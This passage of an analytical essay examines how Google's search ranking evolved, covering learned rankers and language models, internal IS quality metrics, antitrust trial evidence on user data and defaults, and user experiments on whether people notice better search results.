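Here *x* is the raw number, *m* is the midpoint and *s* sets how gradual the rise is. In an invented example, *x* is the number of seconds people stay on a page after clicking on it, *m* is 30 and *s* is 10. A visit of 10 seconds scores 0.12, one of 30 seconds scores 0.50, and one of 60 seconds scores 0.95. These scores would underrate a page that gives a telephone number, since people read the number and leave. An engineer who noticed the problem could lower *m* to 5 for such queries, and the 10-second visit would score 0.62. Correcting the same mistake in a neural network would mean retraining it without knowing what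 else would change.

For most "hand-crafted" signals, Google fits the curve to data by regression, using page contents, clicks and raters' judgments. Kim said that an engineer picks the midpoint by eye only in the extreme case. Regression is a simple form of machine learning, so Google was choosing between small models that people can read and large ones that they can't.

Nayak gave a similar account in the Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). During the call he typed in a query and opened an internal tool that listed the top ten results and each one's score on every main signal, so that an engineer could see why one page ranked above another. He said that ranking at Google started in a style like BM25's, then began to use machine learning, and later relied more on deep learning with RankEmbed, RankBrain and DeepRank.

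RankEmbed is a dual encoder that works well on common queries, but Nayak said it can perform poorly on rare ones. The 2008 worry therefore still applied to at least one learned system 17 years later. Google partly worked around the problem of repair with DeepRank. Engineers could break the model's output down into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and combining these parts with the traditional signals gave better results.

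Google's lawyers took part in both calls while the court was deciding whether to make the company share data with competitors. Much of what Kim and Nayak said supports the argument that competitors could use such data to copy years of careful work, so they had a reason to emphasise the human effort. Kim also said Google's ability to repair signals was a big advantage over Bing, whose systems he called hard to fix, but he was describing a competitor's engine. His basic point is more credible because Lau and Illyes had described the same preference years before the case began.

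### From ranked links to written answers

Language models that write text took longer to reach Google's search page than BERT did. The court dates LaMDA, a Google model designed for conversation, to 2021. In 2023 Google brought forward the public test of its chatbot Bard and launched it one day before Microsoft announced a chatbot for Bing. In court later that year, Google's witnesses still described its Search Generative Experience, which added written answers to the results, as experimental. AI Overviews, the written summaries above the links, followed in 2024. In June 2025 Google was rolling out AI Mode, which gives longer answers, in the United States.

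The WIRED article *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search* describes how, by 2026, AI Overviews on the results page encouraged readers to go on to AI Mode. The writer had recoiled from the summaries in 2024 but now found both features "simply better for many things", including finding an old article that the ordinary links had missed.

This was the most visible change to Google's results in the whole period, but much of the older system is still in use. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said that AI search still narrows the web to relevant pages and ranks them before a model writes the answer, as Search Engine Land's *Google's Jeff Dean* reports. Someone who judged ranking technology by the results page would have seen little change in 2015 and 2019, when Google added its most important new ranking methods, and a great deal in 2024. The progress in 2024 was real, but it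 was mainly in writing answers.

Google may also change the older parts. Nayak said in January 2025 that the company was rethinking retrieval, ranking and the results page from the ground up, with language models in a larger role. He said computing time was one consideration, as it had been for BERT.

### The delays, and the reasons for them

The table gives the delay for each technique with usable dates. RankEmbed is missing because the records don't say when Google launched it.

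| Technique | Available by | In use by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet at Microsoft | 2004–2005 | June 2005 | About a year at most |
| Google's learned alternative to its formula | May 2008 | Unknown, but Google used some learned ranking by April 2015 | Up to 7 years for any learned ranking |
| RankBrain | Project began around 2014 | April 2015, and on all queries by June 2016 | 1 to 2 years |
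| BERT in Google's ranking | 2018 | End of 2019 | About 1 year |
| Conversational language models at Google | 2021 | AI Overviews in 2024, AI Mode in 2025 | 3 to 4 years |

The seven-year figure is the least certain. The name of Google's first machine-learning system is redacted in the notes of Nayak's call, so Google may have adopted a simple learned model well before RankBrain. The delay is much longer if we count until a learned model replaced the whole formula. Nayak testified in 2023, 15 years after Norvig's statement, that Google had not "turned over" its ranking to deep-learning systems and that doing so would be risky.

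Other gaps in the record are just as large. Google's *Lessons from the Deep*, a presentation on the first two years of deep learning in search, would probably fill several of them, but only two slides are public, and their stamped page numbers are 35 apart. Testimony also has to be read with care. Lehman called learning from logs of user behaviour "the main mechanism behind ranking" in a 2020 presentation. When a government lawyer read this to him, he replied that he had been trying to cheer up the logging team during the pandemic, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7* (2023).

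Even with rough dates, the delays vary too much for anyone to allow for them when judging research from Google's results.

Sensible caution explains much of Google's behaviour after 2015. Google still preferred signals that engineers could repair at least nine years after Singhal left, which would be surprising if the preference had been only his prejudice. It also adopted new models quickly when it could confine them to a few results or break their output into readable parts. Some of the problems its engineers had to repair were serious. For example, Nayak recalled a report that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier.

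Inertia is a better explanation for the years before 2015. Norvig had no obvious reason to embarrass his employer, and he named pride as the first cause. Google's advertising team had moved to neural networks sooner, and Microsoft had been running learned rankers for years. Inertia would be a weaker explanation if the blacked-out system dated from soon after 2008.

Google's executives testified that the company had been slow to release language models that write answers because the technology was dangerous, but the government disputed this explanation, according to *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023). The risk was real, since a chatbot can state falsehoods with confidence. But Google moved Bard's launch forward when Microsoft was about to announce its own chatbot, and the judge called the arrival of generative AI in search perhaps the clearest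 example of competition improving quality. At least part of the delay therefore depended on what a competitor was doing rather than on whether the technology was ready.

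## Quality measurements made inside Google

Google measures how much its search results have improved, mainly by paying people to rate them, and the antitrust trial made some of the figures public. The dates when Google adopted new ranking methods don't show the size of the improvement.

### The IS score

Google calculates its main measure of quality, the IS score, from these people's ratings. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023) quotes Nayak's account of how the search team uses it. Engineers score a sample of queries to see how well the search engine is doing overall, then study the queries with low scores to find out what it is missing.

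The trial dealt mostly with a version called IS4@5, which covers the top five positions on the results page. A position can hold an ordinary link or a search feature, such as a map or a box with a direct answer. The rating for the top position counts in full, and the next four count 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as much. The weights add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28

so the first position has 44 per cent of the total weight and the fifth has 9 per cent. nDCG also favours the top of the list, but it gives the fifth result about two-fifths of the weight of the first, twice as much as IS4@5 does.

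Nayak testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by about half a point, to explain what a point means. That is an average over many queries. Wikipedia doesn't help with some of them, and for others the next-best page may be nearly as good, so a half-point loss can include serious harm to a minority of searches. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024), Judge Amit Mehta equated one point with losing twice the information on Wikipedia, which assumes that such losses add up evenly.

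Google staff have warned against relying on the score too much. In internal documents that Oard quotes, they call it an approximation of how useful results are to people. They write that raters may not understand technical queries, can't judge how popular something is, and tend to undervalue fresh results. For example, people who search for "nice pictures" usually want attractive images, but on the day of an attack in Nice, most wanted news and photographs from the French city. Google's Instant Glue system, which uses the last 24 hours of clicks and other behaviour with a delay of about ten minutes, could detect the change and remove the usual block of images. A rater who sees the query weeks later may not know why the news was the better result.

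Live experiments partly make up for this, because they record the behaviour of people who know what they are looking for. But Microsoft's researchers found in 2006 that people click on high-ranked results even when better ones are further down, and this problem affects live experiments too.

Google also measured a large advance in one part of the system. Lehman, the engineer who had predicted BERT's success, testified that BERT did fairly poorly on some newer scoring metrics, while a later language model called MUM reached essentially human level. Google then added MUM as another signal and kept the older ones, including Navboost. Someone looking at the results page could not have known how much that part had improved.

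### Fox's experiment with less user data

One of the main disputes at the trial was whether Google had better results because it had more users. If so, the contracts that brought Google its users would also have held back its competitors' quality. Google's lawyers asked Edward Fox, a computer scientist, to test how much the results depended on the amount of user data available for training. The experiment had four steps:

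1. Google retrained six components of its ranking system on an estimate of the amount of user data that Bing had. They included Navboost, RankBrain and DeepRank.
2. It ran the retrained system on a sample of real mobile queries, and compared it with a frozen copy of the ordinary system.
3. Human raters scored the results, using IS4@5.
4. Fox compared the difference between the two versions of Google with the difference between Google and Bing.

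Google scored 3.924 ± 0.328 points higher than Bing. The frozen version of Google scored only 0.113 ± 0.117 points higher than the retrained one. The ratio is

0.113 / 3.924 = 0.029

so Fox concluded that the amount of user data explained 2.9 per cent of the gap. He testified that he had only guesses about what explained the other 97 per cent, but that it was not user data.

If the margins are the usual 95 per cent ones, the difference between the two versions of Google could be zero. Dividing the top of its range by the bottom of the range for Bing gives 0.230 / 3.596, or 6.4 per cent. Bad luck in the choice of queries therefore probably didn't hide a large effect, but a fault in the design could have.

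Fox's result is compatible with Microsoft's 2006 experiment, in which behaviour data raised a learned ranker's score by about 15 per cent. Microsoft compared a system that had behaviour data with one that had none, while Fox compared two systems that both had a lot of it. The first clicks a company collects may be worth much more than later ones. Nayak testified that additional data does become less valuable as the amount grows, although it still helps a little. In 2017 Google cut the data it used to train Navboost from 18 months to 13, which suggests that the oldest five months added little.

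### Oard's rebuttal

Douglas Oard, the government's expert, argued that Fox had underestimated the effect of user data and overestimated Google's lead over Bing. Both errors would make the percentage too low.

His main objection to the first figure was that Google retrained only six components, which it chose for their expected effect on the ordinary links and not on indexing, spelling correction or search features, which can also benefit from user data. Fox never said that Google had retrained Glue, the system that uses clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes to decide whether and where a search feature appears. IS4@5 counts these features, so anything the experiment left unchanged at the top of the page would reduce the measured effect.

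An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a map and an answer box take the top two positions in both versions, and extra user data raises the rating of each of the three links below by 2 points. Those three positions have 34 per cent of the total weight, so if IS4@5 is a weighted average, the page's score rises by only about 0.7 points.

Oard gave three reasons to doubt the gap with Bing:

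- Google had used IS ratings to train all six components, and Microsoft had not used them for Bing. Google's results may therefore suit the raters better than they suit users.
- Raters saw only the mobile versions of the pages, because Google had decided years earlier to do all its rating that way. In August 2020 Google staff described the two search engines as comparable on desktop computers.
- Google had trouble collecting Bing's results fairly. When it copied whole pages automatically, Bing did not know the user's location, so its local results were worse.

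Google staff noted that their other comparison method had the opposite fault. It gave both engines the location, but it showed Bing's maps and listings and only plain links for Google.

These faults make the gap of 3.924 points a poor estimate of how far Bing was behind, but they matter less for Fox's conclusion. If the true gap was half as large, the share he attributes to the amount of user data would rise only from 2.9 to 5.8 per cent. With the measured effect unchanged at 0.113 points, the amount of user data would explain half the gap only if Google's lead were just 0.23 points. Oard's objections to the 0.113 figure therefore matter more. The IS training may have affected that figure too, since the retrained components could still learn from the raters' judgments, which may have made up for some of the missing clicks.

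Oard also pointed to benefits that this kind of comparison couldn't measure. A frozen system receives no fresh data, so the experiment can't show what Instant Glue contributes on the day of an attack. Engineers also use records of searches and clicks to find weaknesses, think of new methods and decide which changes to launch. Fox's retrained version had less data, but it still used methods that Google's engineers had developed over many years with far more data than Microsoft had.

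Judge Mehta called the experiment interesting but gave it little weight. He reasoned that if Google could match its own quality with Bing's data, it would have used the finding outside the courtroom and saved money by storing less data. Instead, Google did not try to verify the result, and key employees had not heard of the experiment. This reasoning is not very strong, because a company as large as Google can profit from data that improves its results only slightly, and a measurement can be correct even if lawyers asked for it.

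His other main reason, which he shared with Oard, is better. Oard testified that measuring the full value of user data would require replaying 20 years of search engine development. Fox's 2.9 per cent may be a fair estimate of what these six components would lose if they had less data tomorrow, but it can't explain how Google got ahead.

Bing nearly matched Google's quality on desktop computers, a result that can support either side's argument. Bing did this with far less data, which suggests that a search engine can come close to Google's quality without its volume. Judge Mehta took the result as evidence that volume matters, because Microsoft's browser sends Bing more searches on desktops than on phones.

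### The 2020 study of a cut in quality

In 2020, Google also tested how worse search results would affect its revenue by weakening large ranking components, such as Navboost and the handling of synonyms, for about three months. The test lowered quality by 1 IS point, about a quarter of Google's lead over Bing in Fox's comparison. According to the 2024 opinion (paragraph 134, page 48), this drop "correlated with only a 0.66–0.99% decline in global search revenue".

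Judge Mehta summarised the study in paragraph 134 as showing that a significant drop in quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. On page 154 he went further than the figures support and wrote that Google would not lose search revenue at all. Google's advertising revenue was about 146 billion dollars in 2021, so a loss of 0.66 to 0.99 per cent would have been roughly 1.0 to 1.4 billion dollars a year. That is a lot of money, but it is a small share of revenue to lose from a drop in quality that Google's raters could measure clearly.

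We can't infer from the study what a much larger cut would do. Nayak warned that the relationship might not stay linear, and that people might leave in greater numbers if the results became much worse. Three months is also a short time for people to change a habit, so the loss might have grown in a longer study.

Revenue is an indirect measure of satisfaction. About 80 per cent of Google's queries are non-commercial, meaning Google doesn't try to earn money from them with search advertisements. Results for these queries could get worse without immediately affecting revenue. Worse results might even bring in money, if people who can't find what they want search again or click on an advertisement instead.

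Judge Mehta used the study as evidence of monopoly power, because a company in a competitive market would expect to lose customers if it made its product worse. Google had also admitted that it doesn't consider whether users will switch search engines when it changes its own.

The 2020 study suggests that even a substantial change in search quality would be hard to see in Google's accounts. Advertising revenue was about 47 billion dollars in 2014 and had more than tripled by 2021. At the rate in the study, an improvement of ten IS points, more than twice the measured lead over Bing, would have raised revenue by about a tenth. That calculation goes well beyond the range Google tested, but the difference is so large that better results are unlikely to be the main direct cause of the growth. The number of searches on all search engines more than doubled over about a decade, and the court found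 that Google had raised the prices of its text advertisements above the competitive level.

### Defaults and habit

Revenue responds so little to quality partly because many people never choose a search engine. They use the default set in their browser or phone. Google pays Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers to be that default. In 2021 it paid them more than $26 billion, nearly four times all of its other search-specific costs combined. The table shows how US searches reach search engines, using figures that the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted.

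| Route | Share of US searches |
|---|---|
| Defaults under Google's contract with Apple | 28% |
| Defaults under contracts with Android phone makers and networks | 19.4% |
| Defaults under contracts with other browsers, such as Firefox | 2.3% |
| Chrome, when users downloaded it themselves | 20% |
| All other routes | 30% |

About half of all searches therefore go through defaults covered by Google's contracts. Many of the searches in the last row also go to Google, for example when someone visits its website directly.

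Users can change the default, but few do. The court accepted testimony from Antonio Rangel, an expert in behavioural economics, that people do the vast majority of searches by habit. In a 2020 Google study, more than half of US iPhone users were unsure which search engine their browser used. Some participants in a small 2015 study did not notice when Google switched them to Bing.

In 2016 Google estimated that if Apple made another search engine the default, Google would win back 70 per cent of the lost searches on Macs but only 30 per cent on iPhones. Quality can't explain this difference, because Google's lead in quality over Bing was larger on phones. The forecasts show how much people's choice of search engine depends on the ease of switching, since changing the default is harder on a small screen.

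Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Windows and uses Bing by default. Bing has about 80 per cent of searches made in Edge, while Google has about 80 per cent of all searches on Windows. The Edge figure probably exaggerates the power of defaults, since many people who prefer Google have already moved to Chrome. Someone who looked at only one of these figures would think one engine was far better, although the two are close in quality on desktop computers.

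A large difference in quality, or a strong reputation for it, can still overcome a default. When Firefox made Yahoo its default in 2014, most users went back to Google. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that no price from Microsoft could have persuaded Apple to switch to Bing. Smaller changes in quality may barely affect market share.

Google's share of US searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020. During those years Google added RankBrain and BERT to its ranking. Microsoft invested about 100 billion dollars in search over two decades and nearly caught up in quality on desktop computers, yet Google's share on Windows hardly changed.

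A new company could also fail despite having good technology. Neeva, a search engine that relied heavily on AI for ranking, produced its own results for about 60 per cent of its queries, but it closed within four years. Its founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said it failed because it could not attract enough regular users, and that it could not become even an optional default on the main browsers. Google blamed Neeva's subscription model. On either explanation, Neeva's failure is weak evidence about how well its ranking worked.

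Google kept improving its search engine despite weak pressure from customers. In 2017 it found that Bing delivered its first result sooner 98 per cent of the time, and it started a project that succeeded in reducing the delay. Judge Mehta did not accept the government's argument that the default contracts had reduced Google's incentive to innovate. He found little evidence that Google had left innovative technologies unused, and wrote that search had changed dramatically in 15 years, largely because of Google. His finding concerns the company's overall record, so it doesn't rule out delays with particular techniques, such as the learned ranker that Google held back in 2008.

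### The rulings and the appeals

In August 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. The court ordered remedies in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google may no longer make exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser or AI assistants, but it may still pay to be the default and doesn't have to sell Chrome. Qualified competitors can obtain some of its search index and user data for six years.

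Judge Mehta wrote in the same opinion that tens of millions of people were using AI chatbots to find information they had previously found through search. Yet no existing competitor had taken market share from Google. Market share would therefore not have shown the shift to chatbots, just as it had not shown the improvements in ranking.

Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026, and Mulholland (2026) argued for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). They want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak,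 Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In early October 2026, Google was still asking the court to reverse the monopoly finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Google's main argument is that the trial judge applied the wrong legal standard, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). A reversal on that ground would clear Google of breaking the law, but it would not change the results of the 2020 study or settle the dispute between Fox and Oard.

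The data-sharing order could help settle that dispute if it stays in force. If Fox is right, competitors that receive Google's user data should improve only a little. A large improvement would support Oard, provided raters compared each competitor's ranking with and without the new data. The test would be imperfect, because the court narrowed the data Google must share, and competitors would need time to learn how to use it.

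## Experiments on whether users notice better search

Habit and default settings help explain why Google's revenue and market share respond so little to search quality. The response would also be weak if people couldn't tell a better ranking from a worse one, or gained little from the better one. Controlled experiments can separate these explanations because researchers assign each participant a search engine.

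Some of these experiments measure how much people find and how long it takes them. Others ask people which of two result lists they prefer. A better ranking could save someone time without their noticing, and people could prefer a list that doesn't help them finish the task sooner.

### Better rankings with little benefit to searchers

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) compared two ranking formulas, first on a benchmark and then with people. The older formula used simple word counts and word rarity, and the newer one belonged to the same family as BM25. On 14 topics from earlier TREC conferences, the newer formula scored 81 per cent higher in average precision.

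The researchers then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students and had each search on six new topics, three with each formula. The search page looked the same for both formulas. In one task, people had 20 minutes to find as many countries as they could that import Cuban sugar.

People found 39 per cent of the correct answers with the newer formula and 33 per cent with the older one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one topic, Cuban sugar. Hersh and colleagues concluded that benchmarks and user tests do not give the same results.

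The figures also allow a milder conclusion, that searchers benefited on average about as much as the benchmark predicted. The benchmark gain fell from 81 to 17.6 per cent when both formulas were run on the six new topics. The searchers' gain was 18.2 per cent, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

The results for single topics are harder to reconcile with the benchmark. On one topic, the newer formula scored four times the older one's score, but people did no better with it. On two other topics, it scored 26 and 57 per cent lower than the older one, but people did no worse.

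Ranking was only one influence on how many answers people found. People who opened more documents in full found more answers, and Hersh and colleagues connect this with reading speed. Those who knew more about a topic found fewer, possibly because they searched less thoroughly.

*User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) later tested much larger differences in ranking, using result lists with a MAP from 0.55 to 0.95. Thirty people worked on 50 topics, according to a review of such studies, *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010). The time people took to find one relevant document did not differ significantly between better and worse lists. They identified a slightly larger number of relevant documents with the better lists, but only when the difference in MAP was large.

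Even the worst of these lists scored higher than the best run at TREC-8 in 1999. A list with its three relevant documents at ranks 2, 3 and 6 has an average precision of 0.56, and someone who needs just one of them has to skip only one bad result. A perfect list would save them a few seconds, which would be hard to detect among people who read at different speeds. The experiment therefore shows that better ranking adds little to an easy search when the results are already good, but it didn't test poor results.

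### Searching harder with a worse engine

Turpin and Hersh ran another comparison in 2001, in which people had to answer questions. Users of the weaker system got the same proportion right, but entered three times as many queries. In *User Adaptation* (2008), Smith and Kantor report this result and suggest that people succeed with poor search engines because they change how they search. To test this, Smith and Kantor had people search with a version of Google that had secretly been made worse.

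They paid 36 people to search for good sources on 12 topics, and offered a 40-dollar prize to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Everyone used ordinary Google results for the first four topics. For the next four:

- 12 people continued with the ordinary results.
- 12 people got results starting at Google's 300th, on a page altered to look as if the list began with the first.
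- 12 people usually got results from the 300th onwards, but occasionally from the 120th or the first.

One of the researchers judged the sources afterwards without knowing which group had chosen them. Neither group given worse search results differed significantly from the control group in how many good sources it found or how long it took.

The people who always got low-ranked results entered more queries per minute. Both groups with worse results also marked a larger share of the good sources they were shown than the control group did. More than half of this difference came from the control group becoming less thorough. Smith and Kantor suggest that people with plenty of good results may have picked a few and stopped. If so, users don't get the full benefit of a better engine.

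People clearly compensated for much of the damage from worse results, but the claim that they were just as successful is stronger than the data allow. People who always got low-ranked results found 0.6 fewer good sources per search than the control group, compared with an average of 1.7 over all searches. The standard error was 0.41, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 sources to a gain of 0.2. A larger share of the sources they marked were bad, and that difference was significant.

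If compensation hides the effect of ranking, the effect should reappear when people have fewer ways to compensate. *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) supports this. In its tightly controlled search tasks, on pages that offered little interaction, people's performance was strongly related to the precision of the results.

### Gains at both ends of the scale

In an experiment that covered a wider range of search quality, the size of an improvement mattered less than the quality it started from. For *When Will Information Retrieval Be "Good Enough"?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) hired 33 people to search news articles for every part of an answer. One task was to list the 19 US states and territories that held caucuses instead of primaries. The researchers excluded from the analysis six people who had not fully understood the task.

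To control the quality of the results, the researchers started with the output of their own search system and corrected randomly chosen errors until the list reached a target accuracy. They measured accuracy as the average share of irrelevant text ranked below each piece of relevant text, so at 100 per cent all the relevant text comes first. They tested lists with accuracies from 50 to 98 per cent.

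At 50 per cent accuracy, people spent an average of 58 minutes on a topic and found 38 per cent of the answers. At 98 per cent, they spent 40 minutes and found 56 per cent. Better ranking helped a good deal overall, but unevenly. The rate at which people found answers rose steeply between 50 and 60 per cent accuracy, hardly changed between 60 and 90, and rose steeply again above 90.

The researchers' uncorrected system averaged 62 per cent, close to the start of the flat stretch, so people would have found answers at about the same rate even if it had been improved to 90 per cent. Switching from Lucene, a free search program that averaged 48 per cent, to their system would probably have made more difference. This may be why Scholer (2012) lists the experiment among those that found no difference for users, even though it found large differences at the ends of the scale.

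The lowest accuracy levels included only topics that the original system handled badly, and the highest included only topics it handled well. The topics could therefore explain some of the uneven pattern. Allan and colleagues saw the same trends when they analysed the two kinds of topic separately, but they warn that the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

Even with nearly perfect results, people stopped searching after finding little more than half of the answers. They couldn't see what they had missed, so they had no reason to think the search was incomplete. Not seeing the missed answers also makes it hard to judge whether one search engine finds more than another.

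### Two lists side by side

People detect smaller differences when they see both sets of results at once. Sanderson and colleagues tested this with results that research groups had submitted to a TREC web search task. To keep the lists similar, they chose pairs with the same number of relevant documents in the top ten. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

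Each participant saw two lists side by side, with a description of what the searcher wanted, and chose the better list. Some pairs were traps in which one list answered a different query. The researchers rejected the 46 people who failed a trap, which left 296. Several people judged each pair, and the table shows how often the majority preferred the list with the higher nDCG.

| Pairs compared | Number | Preferred the higher nDCG | Tie | Preferred the lower nDCG |
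|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 247 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| Smaller difference in nDCG | 155 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| Larger difference in nDCG | 92 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| One list had nothing relevant | 122 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Both lists had something relevant | 125 | 58% | 9% | 34% |

People agreed with the benchmark much more often than they disagreed. Agreement was significantly higher when one list had no relevant results than when both had some. The average difference in nDCG was about the same in these two groups, so people seem to notice a complete failure more easily than an equally large difference between two usable lists. The apparent effect of a larger nDCG difference was not significant.

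A single person would probably agree with nDCG less often than the table suggests, because voting removes some individual errors. If seven people each had a 55 per cent chance of preferring the better list, a majority of them would prefer it 61 per cent of the time.

Some disagreements may reflect faults in the benchmark. When people wrote down their reasons, they mentioned repeated results, advertising and unclear descriptions as well as relevance, and a relevance score leaves most of these out.

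Two other experiments that Sanderson and colleagues review also let people compare results directly. In one, people saw Google's top ten results beside results 21 to 30, and clearly preferred the top ten. In the other, the researcher merged two rankings into one list and counted clicks. People consistently clicked more on results from the better ranking, though they didn't know they were comparing anything.

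These methods help explain why the experiments seemed to conflict. In a direct comparison, both lists answer the same query, and people can't make up for the worse list by rewording the query. In a performance test, each person uses one system at a time, so differences between people and topics obscure the effect of ranking, and people's extra effort with the worse system reduces it. The preference and performance results are compatible, because people can see that one list is better and still get what they need from the other. Sanderson and colleagues caution that a preference doesn't show that someone will be more satisfied or complete a task more effectively.

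### Missing a change of search engine

Outside an experiment, people rarely see the old and new rankings together. A small Google study from 2015, which became public through the antitrust case, came closer to everyday conditions. Google secretly changed the search engine on people's iPhones from Google to Bing and then interviewed them. Twelve of the 26 participants had not noticed. Participants were interested in switching back, but with no "huge urgency".

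With so few participants, the true share who would miss such a change could be from about 29 to 65 per cent. The study is also weak evidence of how many people noticed a difference in quality, because Bing has its own name and page design, and some of the other 14 may have noticed only those. The 12 who noticed nothing missed the new appearance as well as the new results. The difference in quality was probably larger than most single improvements to Google's ranking, even if the comparison prepared for the trial exaggerated Google's lead over Bing on phones.

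People can also be wrong about the quality of a search engine they don't use. In an experiment reported by Windows Central, researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks. The users' opinion of Bing improved relative to Google, and 33 per cent preferred to keep it. Some explained that "Bing was better than I thought it would be". When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine without a trial, Bing's market share rose by 1.1 percentage points.

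Some of those who kept Bing may not have bothered to change back, since the experiment also found that many people stay with a new default. But the effort of switching can't explain their higher opinion of Bing. Before the trial, many of these people had underrated a free product that was always available to them.

### What a casual observer can infer

The 2015 study gives a rough idea of how much we can learn from someone who hasn't noticed a change. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that their search results have changed substantially or stayed the same. If 46 per cent of people miss a substantial change, and nobody imagines a change that didn't happen, then after noticing nothing the person should put the probability of a change at

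0.46 / (0.46 + 1) = 0.32

A user who notices nothing therefore has some evidence that search did not change, but the chance that it did is still nearly one in three. If 90 per cent of people would miss the change, noticing nothing lowers its probability only from 0.50 to 0.47. A gradual improvement is probably closer to this second case, because the page looks the same and there is no single day on which to compare the results.

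Annual improvements are also small compared with the differences in these experiments. Scores doubled in TREC's first six years, which is about 12 per cent a year, less than the gain that Hersh's experiment with 24 searchers couldn't reliably detect. In Microsoft's 2006 experiment, using click data put a relevant result at the top for about six more of every hundred searches that had such data. Someone who made five such searches a day would get one more good top result every three or four days, and to notice the improvement they would have to remember how often the old engine had failed.

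Easy queries make better search even harder to notice. Old and new ranking methods both give the right result to a person who types a company's name to reach its website, so thousands of these searches would not reveal an improvement. The click data, for instance, helped mostly where results had been poor. Someone who wants to judge progress from their own use would learn more by keeping a list of failed searches and repeating them a year later than by asking whether search feels better.

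## Measurements of search engines from outside

With a list of failed searches, one person could see how an engine had changed for a few dozen queries. People without access to a search company's data have also tried to measure live engines more broadly, by asking experts or by collecting and grading results pages.

### An expert estimate for 1999 to 2009

NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to find out whether TREC had been worth its cost. For *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) surveyed search researchers through the TREC and SIGIR mailing lists. They received 404 responses and based their analysis on the 93 from people at US organisations, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities.

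The survey's respondents imagined using a 2009 search engine to search the web of 1999 on a 1999 computer, and estimated how much faster, if at all, they would find what they needed than with a 1999 search engine. They chose from ranges that went from 0 per cent to 1,000 per cent or more. On average they estimated a gain in speed of 215 per cent, and they credited TREC with 32 per cent of it.

"215 per cent faster" would normally mean 3.15 times as fast. But Rowe and colleagues write that searches took about half as long. They also estimate that Americans, who spent 8.64 billion hours on search over the period, would have needed 18.6 billion hours with engines that had never improved. The ratio is

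18.6 / 8.64 = 2.15

so they evidently treated the 2009 engines as 2.15 times as fast, which is an improvement of about 8 per cent a year. The estimate of hours saved applies the full gain to every year from 1999. If engines had improved steadily instead, the saving would be about 7 billion hours, not 10 billion.

Rowe and colleagues asked researchers these questions because they thought ordinary users would struggle to distinguish better search engines from faster computers and connections.

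### Why the benchmarks did not rise

The Melbourne survey found no upward trend in TREC scores for 1998 to 2008, nearly the same years. This may be because the RTI figure is wrong. It averages opinions about an experiment that nobody ran, and a few extreme answers can dominate an average. If nine people answered 50 per cent and one answered 1,000, the average would be 145. Rowe and colleagues called the estimates highly subjective and left them out of their economic totals. They also say that many people probably answered the survey because TREC had helped them, which makes the 32 per cent especially doubtful.

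TREC could still have improved products while its scores were flat, because companies were using research from earlier years. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked colleagues about search methods, and they led him to a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC. Brewer made it the basis of the Inktomi search engine. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind the companies' own in size.

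Of the possible explanations, links and clicks have the best independent support. In Microsoft's 2006 experiment, a learned ranker that used behaviour data scored about a third higher in mean average precision than a BM25-style formula that already used links. TREC's news collections could not show this kind of gain.

Larger indexes may also have helped. TREC gives every system the same documents, but in RTI's imagined test each engine would search its own index. If the 1999 engine had indexed only part of the web, it could not have returned the missing pages, however well it ranked the rest.

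The two studies also measured different tasks. TREC scored how well a system ranked many relevant documents for a carefully written topic. People searching the web often want a single page, and how quickly they find it depends on spelling correction, the descriptions under each link, and how often they have to reword the query. Improvements to these would save time without changing a TREC score. They may account for much of the gain in speed, since Turpin and Scholer found that better ranking hardly changed how quickly people found one relevant document, at least when the results were already good.

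The direction of the RTI estimate is therefore believable, but its size is little better than a guess. If web search did improve in those years, someone who judged published ranking research by that improvement would have been too optimistic.

### A year of product-review searches

By the early 2020s, the usual complaint was that Google was getting worse. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested this in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024) with 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

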